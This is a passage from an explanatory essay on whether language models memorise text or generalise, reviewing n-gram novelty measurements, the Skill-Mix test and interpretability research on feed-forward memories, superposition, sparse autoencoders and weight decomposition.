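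Block also proposed a hybrid machine that is closer to the dispute about language models. It would have a fairly small number of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like the one in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist. That program was about 200 lines of code and mostly searched for key words. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might reply with a question about what else comes to mind when you think of your father. This one rule works for an unlimited number of sentences, including many that Weizenbaum never thought of, but it contains almost no information about fathers.

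McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that a fair discussion of the table should exclude such tricks and require it to be exhaustive. Shieber's calculation applies to exhaustive tables but not to programs that combine stored phrases with rules, such as Weizenbaum's or an n-gram table with a fallback rule. These programs are small enough to exist, so one can rule them out only by showing that their replies would not be good enough. Weizenbaum's program, for instance, rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its limits.

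### How much generated text is new

When a model's training text is public, researchers can calculate, for each length n, the share of the model's generated n-grams that do not occur in that text. McCoy and colleagues did this in 2021 with small models trained on 40 GB of text. They found that 2–3% of the models' two-token sequences were new, compared with 6% in human writing, but the models' longer sequences were new more often than people's.

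In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) repeated the measurement on a larger scale with the Pythia models, which were trained on the 334 billion tokens of the Pile. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, generated 500 texts of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt.

Merrill and colleagues also needed human writing that was not in the Pile, so they used scientific papers and Reddit posts written after the Pile's cut-off date. The Pile's own test documents were unsuitable because a quarter of them shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text.

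| Length of sequence | New in Pythia's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model repeated more long sequences than people did, but most of its ten-token sequences were new. Many of the repeated sequences came from software licences and standard computer code. One 64-token licence passage appears about 45,000 times in the Pile.

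Larger models repeated longer runs of text from the Pile. At each point in a text, Merrill and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens ending there that also occurs in the Pile. The average was 4.2 tokens for the smallest model and 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for human writing. They suggest that larger models may have more capacity to memorise n-grams, which is consistent with the measurements of storage.

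The amount of repetition also depends on how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. In the main test, the program picked each token at random with the probability the model gave it. When Merrill and colleagues made the program favour more probable tokens, the share of new ten-token sequences fell from 93% to 71%. When the program instead searched for the most probable text as a whole, the model wrote a document containing 408 consecutive tokens from the Pile.

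These results count against the idea that everything a model writes is a passage from its training text. They are weak evidence for anything more, because new sequences are easy to produce. Suppose a table of word pairs is built from two phrases, "fish and chips" and "salt and vinegar". After "and", it can continue with "chips" or "vinegar", so it also produces "fish and vinegar" and "salt and chips". Both are new, although every pair of adjacent words in them comes from the training text. Merrill and colleagues point out that nonsense can be new too. Their example is the word "n-gram" four times in a row, which does not occur in Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens.

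Long word sequences are nearly always new, whether a person or a model writes them, because a training text can contain only a tiny share of the plausible ones. Counting the sequences that don't appear in the training text can also miss copying. If someone replaces every tenth word of a stored passage, no run of ten words survives, but the passage is still mostly a copy.

Newer studies therefore also assess quality. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) scores text by the harmonic mean of its share of new n-grams and a quality grade. This mean is low if either value is low, so random words that make no sense and copies of famous poems both score badly. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) counts an expression as creative only if human readers judge that it makes sense, suits its context and is new.

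### New combinations of familiar skills

A stronger test is to give the model a task that is very unlikely to occur in the training text and check whether it does the task correctly. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) uses 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or distracting from a question with an irrelevant point, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. The model must write a short text that illustrates k skills and one topic, all picked at random. The text can have at most k − 1 sentences, so the model cannot write one sentence for each skill.

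In one case, GPT-4 had to write about duelling and include a metaphor, a self-serving bias, some everyday physics and an inference from what is usually true to a particular case. Its duellist called his victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". He reasoned that most duellists of his reputation are nimble, so he was too, and said that only uneven ground could make him lose. GPT-4's first answer was one sentence too long, but it fixed this when Yu and colleagues asked it to check its answer. When they took the test themselves with four skills, they averaged more than seven minutes per question.

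To estimate how often a combination occurs in training text, they multiplied the frequencies of its parts. If a short passage illustrates a given skill with probability pₛ and is about a given topic with probability pₜ, a text of L sentences should contain a particular combination about

pₛᵏ × pₜ × L

times. The estimates came from RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 check thousands of three-sentence passages for skills and topics. They removed 17 skills that occurred in at least 5% of the passages. For the rest, pₛ was at most 0.0144, pₜ at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion. With five skills, the formula gives 0.07, so no more than about 7% of the combinations can occur anywhere in the text.

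They then counted how often each model got full marks for a combination. Full marks required a text that used every skill, was on the right topic, had the right length and made sense. Each model had three attempts at each combination, and only the best counted. A model got no credit for a skill if it mentioned the skill's name. GPT-4 graded the texts.

| Skills | Average occurrences per combination, at most | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2, 70 billion |
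|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23,000 | 95% | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | 330 | 66% | 4% | 0% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% | 0% | Not tested |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% | Not tested | Not tested |

The results for up to four skills don't show whether GPT-4 can produce new combinations, since every combination could occur in the training text. With five skills, GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of combinations. At most 7% of five-skill combinations could occur in the text, so even if GPT-4 succeeded on all of those, the remaining 5% or so would be new. With six skills, nearly all the combinations it succeeded on would be new.

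The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. The models attempted 100 combinations for each number of skills, and only about 39 of the five-skill combinations and 32 of the six-skill ones would contain none of the 17 common skills. GPT-4's scores therefore represent about five successes with five skills and two or three with six. The formula also assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs.

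RedPajama is also not GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published. If that text had 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3's, the limit would rise to 85% for five skills, far above GPT-4's score, and to 1.2% for six. The estimates come from passages of three sentences, but an answer with six skills can have five. If the frequency of every skill and topic grows in proportion to the length of the passage, the limit for six skills becomes 3.5% with RedPajama and 44% with the larger text. The calculation would then no longer prove that any of GPT-4's successes were new.

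But the calculation very cautiously assumes that GPT-4 succeeds on every combination in its training text. The counting argument requires only success on text that the model could not have stored, and a model probably has not stored a passage that occurs once among trillions of tokens. So some of GPT-4's successes with four skills may count as well.

These scores describe models from 2023. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on the ten skills that Yu and colleagues published. The model still had low accuracy on two of them, both forms of logical inference. Yu and colleagues kept the other skills secret because their early results suggested that training on examples of the test can raise a model's score.

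Yu and colleagues say that a model goes beyond a "stochastic parrot" if it correctly combines skills and topics in combinations absent from its training data. This is a stricter test than writing new sentences, and a table of word pairs would almost certainly fail it. But Bender and her colleagues could accept that GPT-4 passes and still deny that it understands what it writes. The test also cannot distinguish a model with a general grasp of metaphor from one that has learned many typical metaphors and how to adapt them to a topic.

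## What has been found inside trained language models

Researchers have also examined the activations and weights of trained models to see what the parameters do and how many patterns use them, because a model's output doesn't show how the model produced it.

### Pattern detectors in the feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer could in principle be a lookup table with a unit for every pattern. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, checked how close a trained transformer comes to this. Leaving out the biases, they wrote the layer's calculation as

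FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V,

where x is the list of activations at the current position and f is ReLU or a similar function. Each unit has a row of K, called its key, and a row of V, called its value. The dot product of x with the key determines how strongly the unit responds, and the layer adds the value to its output in that proportion. The key therefore works like the pattern in a table entry and the value like the prediction stored with it. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

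Geva and colleagues studied a model with 16 layers of 4,096 units each, trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten units from each layer and found the 25 passages in the training text to which each one responded most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 on average. One unit in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", whatever the sentence was about. A unit in the last layer responded to passages about television programmes, though the passages had no particular wording in common. Patterns of wording were more common in layers 1 to 9, and patterns of meaning in layers 10 to 16.

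These descriptions are weak evidence by themselves, because the strongest examples for a random direction can also form a coherent pattern. The values give a separate check. In up to 3.5% of units in the upper layers, the value's top-ranked token matched the token that followed the unit's strongest example. That is nearly 9,000 times the rate expected by chance, but the tokens did not match in the great majority of units. A few units came close to being table entries. The top-ranked token for one was "line", which was the next word in 84% of its 50 strongest examples, including "ship of the line".

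Each layer's prediction came from adding up many units, whereas a strict table would take it from one entry. On new text, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's units, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68% of cases, no single unit had the same top-ranked token as the layer as a whole.

### Phrases that share neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect more than 100 features of text from the activations of feed-forward neurons, and limited each classifier to a few neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a feature, that neuron may be dedicated to it, but if detecting it takes several, the feature may be spread across neurons that also respond to other things.

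In the early layers, many neurons each responded to a large collection of unrelated n-grams. A neuron that responds to "social security" can't identify the phrase by itself, but a few neurons can identify it together because each responds to a different collection of phrases. Talbot and Osborne's Bloom filter similarly uses several shared bits to identify an n-gram. This lets the model distinguish far more phrases than it has neurons, but phrases that share a neuron don't need to have anything else in common.

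The middle layers, by contrast, contained neurons that seemed to respond to a single general property, such as whether the text was Python code. Gurnee and colleagues warn that nobody can yet prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. They also estimated that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers uses much more superposition than the rest. This estimate is indirect, based on large weights and negative biases, which reduce interference between overlapping features in small networks.

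This is good evidence that arbitrary sharing occurs in real language models, and it concerns the same patterns that the counting argument is about. DeepSeek later designed Engram to take over the recognition of fixed phrases, using a hashed table.

### Books and obscure facts

Models can store text much longer than a phrase. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but that the models they tested had not memorised most books.

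Ahmed and colleagues (2026) did similar tests on commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly word for word. They also recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue, so its low figure doesn't show that it had stored less.

At the measured capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, the roughly 77,000 words of the first Harry Potter book would take up about a millionth of the storage in a 70-billion-parameter model.

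Facts also seem to occupy parameters that most text does not use. In Li's tests of obscure knowledge, the total number of parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores among mixture-of-experts models, while the number that process any one token accounted for only 41%, as we would expect if the experts that a token skips hold facts about other subjects. Li also cites Hong et al. (2025), which found that stronger models have more specialised parameters for storing facts, so better models do not simply share parameters more.

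### An addition table that many tasks use

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) gives the clearest example of shared structure in a commercial model. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using features that are easier to interpret, then traced how these features affect each other and the model's answer.

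Researchers found that a trained language model adds 36 + 59 using two calculations that run side by side. One estimates the size of the answer. The other uses a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and determines that the answer ends in 5. Together, they give 95.

The feature for 6 and 9 also responds in texts that never mention addition. Examples include tables of measurements in which the next entry is the sum of two earlier numbers, and lists of references in which an article's year can be calculated from the journal's founding date and the volume number. The model apparently uses the same arithmetic in all these cases, even though the word patterns around it differ.

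This is the kind of sharing Hinton's argument predicts, but it also involves a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues call features like this one lookup table features because they store the result for a pair of digits. There are only 100 ordered pairs of last digits, but 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. The model generalises by combining a small table with an estimate of size, so finding a table inside a model doesn't show that it has only memorised whole answers.

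The main weakness of the evidence is that the transcoder only approximates the model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Separating recitation from reasoning

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what a model has memorised from its general abilities, although both are in the same weight matrices. They looked at how many examples depend on each direction in which the weights can change.

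Near a low point of the loss, moving the weights a small distance t in some direction raises the loss by about ½ct², where c is the curvature in that direction. For a single memorised passage, the loss curves sharply in some directions, because the model needs precise weights to recite the exact words. These directions differ from passage to passage. A direction that the model uses for many examples has moderate curvature for all of them.

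So averaging over a large amount of text reverses the order. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 on one passage in a million and zero on the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 on every passage. The average curvature is 0.001 for the first and 1 for the second. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore damage recitation more than general abilities.

Calculating every curvature is impossible in practice, because the number of second derivatives is the square of the number of weights. Merullo and colleagues used an established approximation called K-FAC. Consider a change to a weight matrix that makes it read its input along the direction v and write to its output along the direction u. The approximation is

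average curvature ≈ average of (v·a)² × average of (u·g)².

Here a is the list of activations entering the matrix, and g measures how sensitive the loss is to each output. The product is large if activations along v are often strong and the loss often depends on the output along u. A direction that only one passage uses adds almost nothing to either average.

They estimated these averages for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from about 20 million tokens. In three of its 32 layers, they kept the combinations of directions that made up 60% of the total curvature in two of the feed-forward matrices, and removed the rest. The effect depended strongly on the task:

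| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

To measure recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. It did so for 99.9% of passages before the change and 3.4% after. They also tested famous quotations, which they had not used to choose what to remove. The model completed 99.9% of these correctly before the change and 16.1% after.

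Facts lay in between, and common ones survived better than rare ones. Accuracy on questions about a country's largest city barely changed, while accuracy on questions about a company's chief executive fell by 78%. This pattern fits the idea that the model supports common types of fact with more widely used structure. It would be hard to explain if every fact had its own entry of the same kind.

The drop in arithmetic performance is more surprising. In one problem about sheep, the changed model wrote the same steps as before and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. It could still work out which numbers to add, but could no longer add them reliably.

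Merullo and colleagues do not know whether the removed directions held memorised sums or a precise method of calculation. Low average curvature shows that few examples use a direction, but it does not show that the direction stores those examples. For instance, the digit feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku works for many different sums, yet it could easily have low average curvature because only a small share of text requires adding 6 and 9.

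The separation is also imperfect. The change raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, which is about 0.26 more bits per token. A simpler method, which ignored the loss and removed directions according to how strongly the matrices respond to them, did about as well on this model, leaving 3.0% of the memorised passages and 17.5% of the quotations. The curvature method did better on quotations in a 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the simpler method.

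An experiment with image classifiers shows more clearly that both kinds of information can coexist in the same weights. Merullo and colleagues trained a network on photographs, 10% of which had random labels, and it learned 81.6% of these wrong labels. After they removed the low-curvature directions from two layers, the network gave the wrong label for only 3.5% of the mislabeled photographs and the correct one for 66.5%. It had never seen the correct labels for these photographs, so it must have worked them out from what it had learned about other images. The stored labels had been masking this general ability. Accuracy on new photographs also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

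### What sparse autoencoders establish

The most common way to look for superposition in large models is with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another model's activations. It turns the activations into a much longer list of feature values, then rebuilds the activations from these values and a learned direction for each feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large feature values, so most of the values are zero for any given input.

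Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained autoencoders of three sizes:

| Features available | Inactive throughout 10 million tokens | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

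On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Many features responded to the same subject in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. When Templeton and colleagues changed a feature's strength, the model's output often changed in ways that matched the feature's apparent meaning.

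Templeton and colleagues took superposition as a hypothesis and chose the number of features themselves, so their result doesn't show that Claude represents millions of features in a layer with far fewer dimensions. An autoencoder with 34 million directions in that layer will have some that overlap, regardless of how the model works. The number of active features also kept rising with the size of the autoencoder, so it isn't a count of the features in the model.

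One reason for the rise is feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. A feature for bridges might split into features for different bridges, even if the model doesn't treat those bridges separately. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could give every training example its own feature, which would make it a lookup table of the model's activations even if the model contained no such table.

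Shi and colleagues define superposition as having feature directions that overlap and a single decoder that recovers every feature to a stated accuracy. Researchers can check the decoder's accuracy in a toy network, where they know the true feature values. In a language model, they have only the autoencoder's estimates and no true values to compare them with.

For this reason, Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale. The claim at the low end is that the activations contain information about the feature, which a successful classifier can support. The claim at the high end explains the network's computation, which requires changing the feature and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Templeton and colleagues' experiments that changed features rank higher on this scale than their descriptions of when the features were active. The experiments show that some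 directions affect what the model does, but not that the model itself uses the whole list of features.

In a 2026 study that Shi and colleagues describe, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests, so a good score on those tests can't show that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses.

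*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the individual feed-forward neurons Geva and colleagues had studied are almost as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. So here too, finding features that are easy to interpret does not by itself show that a method has undone superposition.

Sparse autoencoders show that a layer's activations contain many recognisable properties, and that some of these influence the output. They don't establish how many features the model represents, or that the features overlap because the layer has too few dimensions to keep them separate. Because sparse autoencoders describe activations, even a perfect list of features would not show which parameters the model shares.

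### Splitting the weights themselves

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested parameter sharing more directly by taking apart a model's weights. The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, and had learned from part of the Pile. They wrote each of its 24 weight matrices, apart from those that convert tokens to activations and back, as a sum of simple pieces:

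W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. The sum can have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can find pieces that overlap. A separate network estimates which pieces the model needs at each token. Training makes the list of necessary pieces as short as possible while requiring the output to stay nearly the same when the other pieces are removed.

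The output also has to stay the same whichever unnecessary pieces are removed, whether completely or in part. Without this condition, the method could find a lookup table in any network by creating one piece for each training example that gives the right output when used alone, and treating all the others as unnecessary. The condition rules out this false table because leaving in any of the other pieces would disrupt the output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore searched for the combinations of removals that disrupted the output most, and trained the pieces so that the output would stay the same even under those removals.

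Of the 38,912 pieces available, the model used about 10,000. It used 205 of them on an average token, so an average piece contributed to about one token in 49. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the number that were regularly active stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active features in transcoders grew roughly in proportion to the number available. The stable count suggests that the pieces reflect the structure of the model and not just the settings of the method.

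Two pieces in the second layer were necessary on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Together they direct attention to the tokens just before the current one, across several attention heads. Other pieces are more specialised. One responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&", so it would be active in both "fish and" and "salt and". Another responds to the word "it", and several respond to the first character of an emoticon but not to the same character elsewhere.

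The key matrix in the second layer's attention has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights and 48 pieces in use. Each piece is spread over the whole matrix, so a typical weight is the sum of contributions from many pieces and affects all the patterns that use them. Describing the 48 pieces takes only 48 × (768 + 768) = 73,728 numbers, an eighth of the number of weights. The pieces therefore share weights even though the matrix has more than enough weights for the pieces the method found.

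In one example, the text opened an angle bracket and then listed "u" and "v", and the model gave the closing angle bracket a probability of 54.7%. Removing two feed-forward pieces reduced this to 4.6%. The model then favoured other closing symbols, such as a round bracket, so it still represented the need for a closing symbol but no longer the correct kind. Part of the information about the opening bracket had reached the later position through the general mechanism for attending to recent tokens. This is an example of composition, in which the model combines a mechanism that works for any text, a feature shared by many kinds of brackets and a feature for one particular kind.

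Some decompositions also showed signs of arbitrary sharing, in which a single piece seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when its input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. A toy network stores two features in one dimension the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty that encourages the method to split such pieces. The penalty makes the results easier to interpret, but it also means that a list of pieces with one job each is partly a product of the method.

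The decomposition is also incomplete. It predicts text almost as well as the original model when all the pieces are in place, but with only the necessary ones it does about as well as the original did after 8–12% of its training. Removing the supposedly unnecessary pieces usually has little effect, but a long enough search finds combinations whose removal completely changes the output. Those pieces must therefore matter more than the method indicates, and the true number of pieces at work on a token is probably higher than 205. The bracket example needed 158 pieces to withstand a short search for damaging removals. A simpler account with 14 pieces gave the right answer when everything else was removed, but failed when some of the other pieces could stay.

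It is not yet clear whether the method works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one feed-forward matrix of Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They tested whether another language model could identify which of five texts did not activate a given piece of the matrix. The other model succeeded 20% of the time, no better than guessing. The pieces also overlapped heavily in the tokens that activated them.

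Cao and colleagues proposed a different method, which ties each piece of a matrix to a feature in the activations, much like a sparse autoencoder feature. It scored 62% on the same matrix, and the pieces overlapped little. They also applied it to a matrix from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. In GPT-2, it recovered parts of a known mechanism for predicting which of two names comes next, including the induction heads that copy earlier text.

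To get these results, Cao and colleagues fixed the number of pieces in advance. They also dropped the requirement that unnecessary pieces be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. That requirement stops a decomposition from turning general machinery into a table of special cases. Their pieces are easier to interpret and come from much larger models, but the researchers can't yet show whether a specialised piece is a real division in the model's weights or one the method introduced.
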